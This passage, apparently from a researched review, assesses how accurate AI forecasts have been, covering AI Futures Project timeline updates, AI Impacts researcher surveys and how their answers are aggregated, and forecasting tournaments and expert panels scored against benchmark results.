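Partly for this reason, the August update added a method based on how many times faster AI makes programmers. It assumes that this speed-up, minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. If the speed-up is u now and must reach U, and the doubling time is D months, the wait is D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)). Kokotajlo's medians were a speed-up of 2 now, a required speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. These give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and a date of May 2028. If AI makes programmers only 1.2 times as fast, the top of the range from METR's second trial, the date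 moves to May 2029. The doubling time is the weaker input, because its estimate relies heavily on surveys in which Anthropic's staff rated their own productivity.

AI Futures Project also tried a method based on revenue, and Kokotajlo became more confident because all three methods gave similar dates. However, he chose the main inputs for each, so the methods are less independent than their agreement suggests. AI Futures Project says it tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but may have been biased towards its existing views.

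On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates much earlier. All of them now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They defined this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given a 50% chance that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

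The main reason was METR's investigation of Anthropic, from which they inferred that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
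| Extend the staff-reported speed-up exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much work it automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point of Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the full model that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

The earliest date deserves the least weight, because it comes from runs that had been very unlikely under the model. The update also depends heavily on METR's central estimate. If the overall pace were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the same reasoning would give a pace of only 1.24 for AI alone, and much of the reason for the update would disappear.

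Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks forecasters should have updated their forecasts months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress. Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the companies' records of agents at work.

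The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments or companies do, a missed date will be only weak evidence that the forecasters were wrong.

### A long record of one-year predictions

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, has one of the longest public forecasting records. Each edition since 2018 has ended with six to ten predictions for the next year, and the following edition grades them. Through 2026, State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half.

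How partial hits are counted matters most for the latest set. Of the ten predictions made in 2025, two were hits, five were partial hits and three were misses, so the success rate is 20% if partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. Among predictions from 2018 to 2024, those about companies and products did best, scoring 75% with half credit for partial hits. Those about investment and geopolitics scored 38%, though there were only four of each.

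Many of the failed predictions were right about the direction but too early. The 2018 edition predicted that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become part of the trade war between the United States and China. This had not come true after a year, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

It is hard to say how much skill these figures show. The report gives no probabilities for its predictions, so nobody can check their calibration. Its stated preference is for unlikely events, for which 48% could be excellent, but there is no simple forecast of the same events for comparison.

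### How far ahead of events were company leaders?

Todd concludes that company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic over the past 18 months, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. This correction is useful for near-term claims but imprecise over longer periods, since a forecast for two years away becomes one for two to six years away. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 would fit the rule even if it came true as late as about 2030.

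The rule also fits some leaders better than others. Musk's prediction for 2025 was a year late by the end of 2026, and jessicata's list includes other predictions that failed badly. Todd's claim is better supported for measurable quantities. *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

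### Who picks, who grades and who gains

jessicata and Todd reached nearly opposite conclusions about recent predictions, partly because they looked at different kinds. She collected striking statements, and warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. He looked mainly at numerical forecasts of benchmarks and revenue. Neither took a random sample, so her eight predictions out of eleven that were too fast do not mean that 73% of all AI predictions are.

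The same selection affects predictions of human-level AI. Someone who expects it in 2100 has little reason to announce it. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that survey respondents gave dates roughly a decade later. Optimists are also more likely to choose a career in AI. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* estimates that this career selection makes experts' dates decades too early, with a larger bias among AGI researchers.

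Timing also biases lists of failed AGI predictions. Until human-level AI arrives, only dates that have passed can be proved wrong, so every failure is a prediction that was too early, including all 15 in Armstrong and Sotala's data. Someone who predicts too late a date, such as 2080, can't be proved wrong until AI arrives. Predictions of a score on a fixed date are a fairer test because they can turn out too high or too low. Todd's evidence is therefore more informative about recent benchmark progress than a list of failed AGI dates.

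Most of the graders, including the *State of AI Report*, *AI 2027* and Todd, graded their own predictions, although the first two publish enough detail for outsiders to dispute the grades. Self-grading is not always flattering, as Todd's account of his errors shows, but it lets forecasters decide which measures count.

Predictors often have something to gain as well. AI companies need investors, and Amodei was predicting the use of a product his company sells. One member of the *AI 2027* team worked for a fund that had invested in Anthropic. The AI Futures Project also campaigns for a slowdown, and predicting early dates makes a slowdown seem more urgent. The reputations of critics such as Marcus depend on AI disappointing people. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict.

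These interests justify checking a forecast, but not assuming that the opposite is true. Todd's evidence suggests that company leaders, who had the most to gain from optimism, were still more accurate than most people who discounted their predictions. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their predicted dates later, even though this weakened their case for urgency and brought them unwelcome headlines.

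## Surveys of AI researchers, checked against what happened

Surveys avoid one weakness of public predictions, because respondents are asked for a date instead of volunteering one. The best-known surveys of AI researchers, run by AI Impacts, have a mixed record. In 2016, respondents did fairly well on tasks whose outcome was known about six years later. In 2022, they predicted that several tasks were years away when AI systems had already done them or would do them within months. In 2024, their median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Their dates for human-level AI also shift by decades when the question is worded differently.

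### Who answered

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four rounds of the survey. For the first two, her team wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 she added four more venues. The table gives the years in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance of HLMI and a 50% chance of full automation of labour. Full automation means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

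| Round | Answers | Response rate | HLMI | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The HLMI dates and the details of the latest round come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The earlier dates for occupations come from Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) and the journal version of the 2023 survey by Korzekwa and others. Sarma and colleagues give 2060 rather than 2059 as the HLMI date from the 2022 survey.

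For the latest round, the team emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake. It did not publish the results until September 2026, so even the newest available answers predate nearly all the progress of 2025 and 2026.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains how the team tries to keep the sample fair. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team paid respondents about $50 and sent many reminders. Each person saw a random selection of the questions, and 95% of those who answered at least one finished the survey. The 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey this large. A review of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but led its author to expect around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

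A low response rate distorts the results only if the people who didn't reply would have answered differently, and some of them would have. In 2023, researchers whose first degree was from Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average, and they expected HLMI earlier. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks its 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Both gaps probably make the survey's dates somewhat late, the second because company researchers see new models first. Sarma and colleagues also mention that optimists tend to choose careers in AI, which would make the dates too early.

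### From three answers to one date

Half of the respondents name the years by which they think HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give the probability that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person supplies only three points on a curve that shows the chance of HLMI being feasible by any given year.

For the first three rounds, the survey team fitted a gamma distribution to each person's points. This smooth curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three. The team chose the curve that minimised Σ(pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)², where pᵢ is a stated probability and p̂ᵢ is the curve's value at the same point. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that this sometimes badly misrepresented people's answers. One respondent thought an event 90% likely within 150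 years, but the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely. Most fits were acceptable, though, and using curves that passed through all three points hardly changed the combined result.

The method of combining the curves matters much more. The survey team averages everyone's probabilities for each calendar year, and the headline date is the year in which that average reaches 50%. Suppose five people give HLMI a 5%, 10%, 20%, 80% and 95% chance by 2040. The average is 42%, more than twice the median of 20%, because two people gave high probabilities. For later years the effect reverses, because a few people who think HLMI almost impossible pull the average below the median.

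Averaging the years people name would be far worse. In 2023 the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310 years, because a few people gave enormous numbers. For the automation of all occupations, the mean was about 784,000 years.

Adamczewski prefers the median, though he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. He also pools the questions about tasks and occupations. His version of the 2023 forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, while the published HLMI forecast from the same survey gives 20% by 2031 and 50% by 2047. His recommendation to show how much people disagree may be more useful. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

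### Asking for a year or a probability

The two halves of the sample should produce roughly the same curve, because AI Impacts assigns people to them at random. They don't. These were the median answers about HLMI in 2023:

| People who named a year | People who named a probability |
|---|---|
| 10% chance within 5 years | 10% chance within 10 years |
| 50% chance within 20 years | 30% chance within 20 years |
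| 90% chance within 50 years | 50% chance within 40 years |

Forecasts from people who named a year reached a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2043, while forecasts from people who named a probability reached it in 2063. The published date of 2047 combines the two. There was a similar gap in 2016, when the median year for a 50% chance was 40 years away, but people asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years said 30%. One possible reason is that naming a year encourages people to assume the event will happen.

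The effect is less regular for narrower tasks. Levermore (2023) checked ten such tasks in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* and found that asking for a probability gave a later forecast for five, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two.

The 20-year gap is slightly larger than the total 19-year change in the HLMI date between 2016 and 2024. The changes between rounds are still more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical and any effect of the wording should be similar each time. The drop from 2059 to 2047 needs a little more caution, because the survey went from two publication venues to six at the same time. The drop also followed the release of ChatGPT, which is a more obvious explanation.

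### Every task or every occupation

The 56-year gap between 2042 and 2098 is harder to explain, because the two questions differ mainly in whether they ask about tasks or occupations. According to the survey report, an occupation is either a complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so HLMI would mean that full automation had already arrived or was close. A person with consistent beliefs should therefore give nearly the same date for both. The instructions for both questions also tell people to consider what is feasible and ignore the speed of adoption, so slow adoption should not explain the gap.

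Some of the difference may come from the context in which the questions are asked. Respondents reach the full automation question after estimating dates for several specific jobs, such as truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher. Having just thought about how hard it would be to replace a surgeon, they may look for the job that is hardest to automate, whereas "every task" in the HLMI question is abstract and easy to accept without much thought. Only the HLMI question asks respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The 2024 report says the reason for such a large gap is unknown.

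Alexander argues that most respondents have no settled opinion. Many of them build vision programs or robot arms and may never have considered the question, so they produce an answer on the spot, and small cues affect it. He compares this with a 2010 poll in which more Americans supported letting "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals". The 2023 data fit his explanation for some respondents but not all. In the forecasts for 2080, the answers about occupations split into one large group near 0% and another near 100%, so some people evidently held strong, opposing views.

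Readers mostly hear about the earlier date. Of 20 articles Adamczewski checked that cited the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the later date for occupations. Anyone who quotes 2042 as "what AI researchers expect" is choosing the earlier of two answers to almost the same question.

Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved two years earlier, while the date for occupations moved 26 years later. Since then, both have moved earlier in every round.

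### The 2016 milestones

Human-level AI has not arrived by the survey's definition, so nobody can score the dates forecast for it yet. But Levermore scored the 2016 survey's 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a history essay, in February 2023. He used the answers of respondents who named years. The survey counted a milestone as feasible if a leading laboratory could achieve it within a year of trying, so he compared the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey with public achievements within six and a half years.

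He judged that 10 of the 32 had happened. The respondents had expected about nine, and their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19. He then recalculated the score with every forecast shifted earlier or later. The table adds three simple forecasts for comparison.

| Forecast for the 32 milestones | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Respondents' actual forecasts | 0.19 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.21 |
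| Every wait 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.26 |
| Every wait 1.5 times longer | 0.27 |
| 31% for every milestone, the share that happened | 0.21 |
| 50% for every milestone | 0.25 |
| No change: none will happen | 0.31 |

The respondents clearly beat the no-change forecast and judged the overall pace about right. They did only slightly better than a forecast of 31% for every milestone, although nobody could have known that percentage in advance. Levermore also shuffled the forecasts among the milestones at random and got a score of 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the respondents knew which areas would advance first. But he shuffled them only once, and that score was somewhat worse than average. With forecasts rounded as he rounded them, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

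The score also depends on judgements about which milestones were achieved. A milestone that respondents gave a 10% chance adds 0.01 to the total if it isn't achieved and 0.81 if it is. Changing that judgement for one milestone moves the average over 32 milestones by 0.025, and two such changes would erase the respondents' lead over the flat forecast. Levermore was 90% confident that between 7 and 15 milestones had been achieved. He probably undercounted, because a laboratory might have been able to do something without having done it or announced it. But his rounding counted against the respondents. If someone gave 10% at three years and 50% at ten, he used 10% for the date in between.

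Alexander compared the median dates with the dates of actual achievements in mid-2023, and also found no overall bias. Of the milestones he could grade, respondents had been too early on six and too late on six. This table shows some of his judgements beside the dates that a new set of respondents gave in 2022:

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
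| Write a simple sorting program in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by mid-2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Not by mid-2023 |

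Coding and open-ended questions came early, the history essay came on time, and several games and physical tasks came late. Only the video game Angry Birds fell outside the respondents' 90% range. Alexander lists two milestones, transcribing accented speech and building a 3D model from a video, as achieved in one table and not yet achieved in another, so his totals are 11 and 9, while Levermore's is 10.

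Respondents also seem to have favoured round numbers, which is another reason for caution. In 2016, their median date for 15 of the 32 milestones was 2026, exactly ten years away. Scoring the forecasts at the ten-year mark would be a much harder test, because about half of those 15 milestones should have been feasible by then.

### Dates for things already done

The 2022 respondents answered the same questions and did much worse. By Alexander's count, all nine milestones achieved by mid-2023 came before the respondents' median date, and respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so early.

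AI systems had already reached three of the nine milestones before the survey began. A poker program called Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019, but the median respondent expected this in 2027. These AI researchers made the same kind of mistake as the members of the public in Meikle's study of dates for past achievements. They may have assumed that a survey about the future would not include things that had already happened, though a few did answer zero years.

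That excuse does not apply to the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey closed, which included answering factual questions better than an expert and explaining moves in a game. Respondents had expected these to take between four and ten years. The order in which they expected AI to reach the milestones correlated only weakly with the actual order, at 0.1 to 0.2.

Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable and add it to the current year. Platt's Law, an old joke along these lines, holds that forecasts always put human-level AI about 30 years away. If respondents chose dates this way, every date would slip by six years between 2016 and 2022, but there would be no slip if they were estimating a fixed date and had learned nothing new. The median slip was three years, halfway between the two.

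On this account, the 2016 forecasts succeeded partly by luck. People guessed that moderately hard things were five to ten years away, which happened to be true in 2016. In 2022 they guessed much the same, but by then many of these things were months away.

The forecasts did fail, but they reflect fewer separate mistakes than the count of milestones suggests. A single product met five of the nine, so someone who underestimated how well language models would answer questions would have missed all five. Respondents who worked on robots or vision had no special reason to expect ChatGPT. Still, the 2022 survey closed two years after GPT-3, and the typical published machine-learning researcher had not concluded that question-answering was close.

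### Mathematics

The largest apparent error is in forecasts about mathematics. In the 2016 survey, the median date for AI to prove new theorems as difficult as those in top journals was 2066. In the 2022 survey it was 2037, although respondents gave later dates than in 2016 for most other milestones. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked when AI would solve a long-standing unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Todd reports a median of about 2054, 30 years after the survey, which is consistent with Platt's Law.

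That date seems inconsistent with the same survey's date of 2042 for HLMI. It is hard to see why machines that do every task better than people would need another twelve years to solve a Millennium problem, although they would not be certain to solve one, since people have failed at most of them. As with occupations, respondents seem to have judged a specific achievement more sceptically than a general one that nearly includes it.

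The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose members had volunteered to make repeated forecasts, expected faster progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. This is an easier target, because a solution by a human mathematician with a lot of help from AI would count. If the 60% were spread evenly over the fifteen years to 2040, it would come to 4% a year, so a solution in 2026 would still have surprised most of the panel.

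In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved one of these problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids flow. Mathematicians do not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions must always stay smooth or can develop a point where the equations break down. According to Todd, nobody had formally validated the result as of 24 October. Zvi later reported a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also a Millennium problem. If either result is correct, the forecasters expected progress to be slower than it was.

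If either proof holds, the 2024 median was about 28 years too late. It is harder to say how harshly to judge the respondents, because we can't tell from a median how much probability they gave to 2026. Someone who gave the event a 15% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2054 would have been surprised, but their forecast was not unreasonable. The panel's forecast of 60% by 2040 would count as a success, with a respectable squared error of 0.16, even though the timing probably surprised its members.

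Neither proof is needed to judge the older forecasts about theorems. Todd counts hundreds of other important open problems that AI had solved by October 2026. If even a few of these solutions are good enough for a top journal, the date predicted in the 2016 survey was 40 years too late and the date predicted in the 2022 survey was 11 years too late.

### Whether present methods are enough

In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research. Its survey asked researchers about methods instead of dates, and 76% of the 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI.

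A researcher can think that current methods need an important addition and also expect someone to find it soon, so this does not imply that AGI is far away, though people often cite it as evidence that it is. Both views were common in a newer and much smaller survey. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes this poll of 103 AI researchers, which the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. In it, 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 19% thought current methods were sufficient and 26% thought they might be. Yet 22% said AGI already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years.

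The fall from 76% to 52% does not show that researchers changed their minds, because the two surveys had different questions and respondents. The AAAI question is also hard to score, because researchers might disagree about whether the reinforcement learning behind much of the recent progress is a new method or a form of scaling, and both sides could claim to have been right.

### What noisy answers are worth

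Averaging many poor guesses can produce a good one, but only if the errors are independent. If 1,000 people were each wrong by about 30 years in random directions, their average would typically be wrong by only about one year. If they also all shared a bias of ten years too late, the average would keep that error however many people answered. Question wording causes this shared kind of error, so a larger sample makes the survey's averages more precise but doesn't narrow the gap between 2042 and 2098.

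AI Impacts calls the forecasts rough estimates but argues that they are useful because people who decide how to regulate or fund AI already rely on guesses about the future, and many fairly well-informed guesses are often better than one person's unstated guess. Alexander adds that people tend to use uncertainty selectively. When told that the forecasts are bad, they disregard the survey and keep their own opinion, concluding that AI will come later than forecast if they already expected slow progress, or sooner if they expected fast progress.

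The 2022 and 2024 respondents expected slower progress in language and mathematics than occurred, and the HLMI date has moved earlier in every round. If nothing else changes, someone with a 50% date of 2059 should move it slightly later after a year passes without HLMI. Successive groups moved it earlier, so each must have found progress faster than the previous group had expected. This is some reason to treat 2042 as more likely too late than too early, especially as those answers are two years old.

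It is a weaker reason than it looks, because a poor record on short-term milestones need not carry over to long-term ones. Levermore found no evidence on whether good short-term forecasters are also good over long periods, and he applied this caution to the respondents' success in 2016. It applies equally to their failure in 2022. The 2023 survey will soon offer another test, this time of medium-term forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the survey's 2024 preprint, reports that respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing site from scratch or write a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's. They also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027.

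HLMI also differs from the milestones in that it requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on whichever task takes longest. The 2016 respondents predicted progress too late for code and open-ended questions but too early for laundry and several games, and Levermore judged that robotics had progressed more slowly than they expected. A researcher could therefore be decades too late about mathematics and still be too early about HLMI, if machines still can't do a task such as folding laundry by the date predicted for HLMI.

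## Forecasting tournaments and standing panels

Organisers of a forecasting tournament ask each participant many questions and reward accuracy. Members of a standing panel answer new questions every month or so, which shows whether the same people change their minds. Participants usually spend much longer on their answers than survey respondents, but most have underestimated how fast AI benchmark scores would rise. One self-selected group of AI enthusiasts came close on several benchmarks in 2025, but their forecast for AI companies' revenue was only about half the actual figure.

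### Steinhardt's contests

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, ran some of the first contests to forecast benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. AI experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred. Sarma and colleagues quote Steinhardt's finding that the real scores fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions", meaning forecasters had thought such high scores very unlikely.

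Superforecasters from Hypermind, a forecasting company, were furthest off. The best calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt and from the combined users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. Superforecasters mostly earned their reputation in geopolitics, where expecting little change is often right, and the same expectation may have made their forecasts less accurate here.

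### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. It invited superforecasters and experts to predict threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute has published two different breakdowns of the 169 participants. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while a post by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reverses the numbers. The discrepancy does not affect the results below, because the institute reports the groups separately.

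Participants worked in four stages and could win money for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay the winner, so the organisers also rewarded people for correctly guessing what other participants would say. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, who helped run the tournament, says his team spent about six months writing definitions, because earlier authors had used "risk from AI" for anything from annoyance to human extinction.

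By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
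| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the olympiad, the main competition for school-age mathematicians, the squared errors are 0.95 for superforecasters and 0.84 for experts, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The experts did better on all four questions, but improvements in the same language models drove all four results, so the table is weaker evidence of the experts' advantage than four independent questions would be.

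One participant's account suggests why the superforecasters were so sceptical. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He found that many of his colleagues dismissed recent progress as the kind of hype that had preceded earlier disappointments. He could not change their minds, partly because the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions. He did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants.

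ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared within months, and one AI forecast soon looked too low. The median superforecaster had expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, but a leak in 2023 put GPT-4's cost at $63 million. When the institute went back to some participants in May 2023, they mostly kept their forecasts. Metaculus users, however, raised their estimated chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI from 6% to 15% between summer 2022 and mid-2023. Their stronger reaction doesn't show that they judged the new evidence better, because Metaculus may attract people who already worry about such risks.

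The climate questions produced the opposite error. Participants predicted the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, and how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air:

| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of renewable hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

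The experts predicted 60 times as much carbon capture as took place, and the superforecasters predicted 32 times as much. Experts expected faster technical progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Their better results on the AI benchmarks may therefore be partly due to a general optimism about technology.

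### Why simple methods were hard to beat

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That is roughly the gap between an average performer and one in the bottom 3%.

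But individual forecasters, including the superforecasters, did not beat a no-change forecast or a simple extension of the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the fact that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. On such questions, a no-change forecast can beat even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Suppose 20 unrelated events each have a 3% chance of happening. There is a 54% chance (0.97^20) that none of them happens, in which case forecasting 3% every time gets a Brier score of 0.0009, while forecasting 0% every time gets a perfect score of zero.

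Predicting no change works much worse when something unusual happens, as it did in AI. A participant who predicted no change on MATH would have missed a very large rise. The overall result is therefore a poor reason to expect AI to stop improving, though it shows that most people added little to simple methods on ordinary questions.

Combining forecasts helped a lot. The group medians were about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals. There was weak evidence that they beat the no-change forecast, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. A small example shows why a median helps on some questions and not others. Three people give an event a 5%, 20% and 50% chance, so their median is 20%:

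| | Average of the three individual Brier scores | Brier score of the median |
|---|---|---|
| The event does not happen | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| The event happens | 0.60 | 0.64 |

When most of the group leans the right way, the median scores far better than the typical member because it discards the outlying forecast of 50%. But that forecast is the best one if most of the group leans the wrong way, and the median still discards it. Most participants leaned the same wrong way on the AI benchmarks, so taking the median could not correct their error.

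### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so accuracy did not show whose views about the next century to trust, which the institute had hoped it would. The test had limited power because participants had similar scores and only some of the 38 questions were about AI.

A follow-up study suggests that more short-run questions would have settled little. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that his team brought together 22 people with extreme views. One group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the other at 0.1%. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring their views closer. They estimated that the answer to even the best question would narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage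 point.

The sceptics and the worried group mostly agreed about how capable AI would become. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about what would happen then, and how soon. The original tournament gave a similar result. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and raised it only to 1% when told to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. A person can therefore predict next year's benchmark scores very well without special insight into AI's long-run dangers.

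The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a standing panel in June 2025. Murphy and colleagues describe 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The institute chose them partly for prominence because it wanted people policymakers would be likely to consult. The panel also has 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, and the institute puts the same questions to members of the public.

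To forecast a quantity, panelists usually give their 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile. In the first three rounds, experts typically spent 44 minutes on each survey. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from disagreement among experts and the other half from individual experts' own uncertainty, so the median alone leaves out much of the uncertainty.

Some outcomes are already available, mostly from Todd, who is himself a panelist:

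| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33%, perhaps 53%, around the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
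| Share of work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |

The experts' FrontierMath forecast was about four years too late. Only 23% of them had a median forecast of at least 90% for 2030.

The programming forecast failed even sooner. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best score to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%.

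Todd gives the score at the end of 2025 as 53%. A reader who commented on the institute's post explained that the hard set had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, or 33%. A score of 53% would be eight problems. The institute called 33% the minimum for the final outcome, because the website adds new sets of problems and later models could do better. Either of these would explain Todd's higher figure. The experts' forecast of 14%, or about two problems, was too low compared with either score.

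The size of the miss is uncertain, though, because there are so few problems. Each is worth almost seven percentage points, and a model that solves a third of such problems on average could easily score ten points higher or lower by luck. The same reader noted that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems to those AI could already solve, a smaller advance than the jump from 7% to 33% suggests.

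The time-horizon forecasts look better, but they imply an odd slowdown. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 implies doubling about every seven months. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours, and the experts' median was 2030. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes only 1.2 more doublings, so this implies doubling roughly every three years. The superforecasters' median was 2028, which implies doubling every 10 to 20 months. The public's median was 2037.

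Some experts may have had good reasons to expect a sharp slowdown after 2026, but some may also not have checked whether their answers to the two questions were consistent. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, and that model alone accounted for most of the growth the panel had expected by December.

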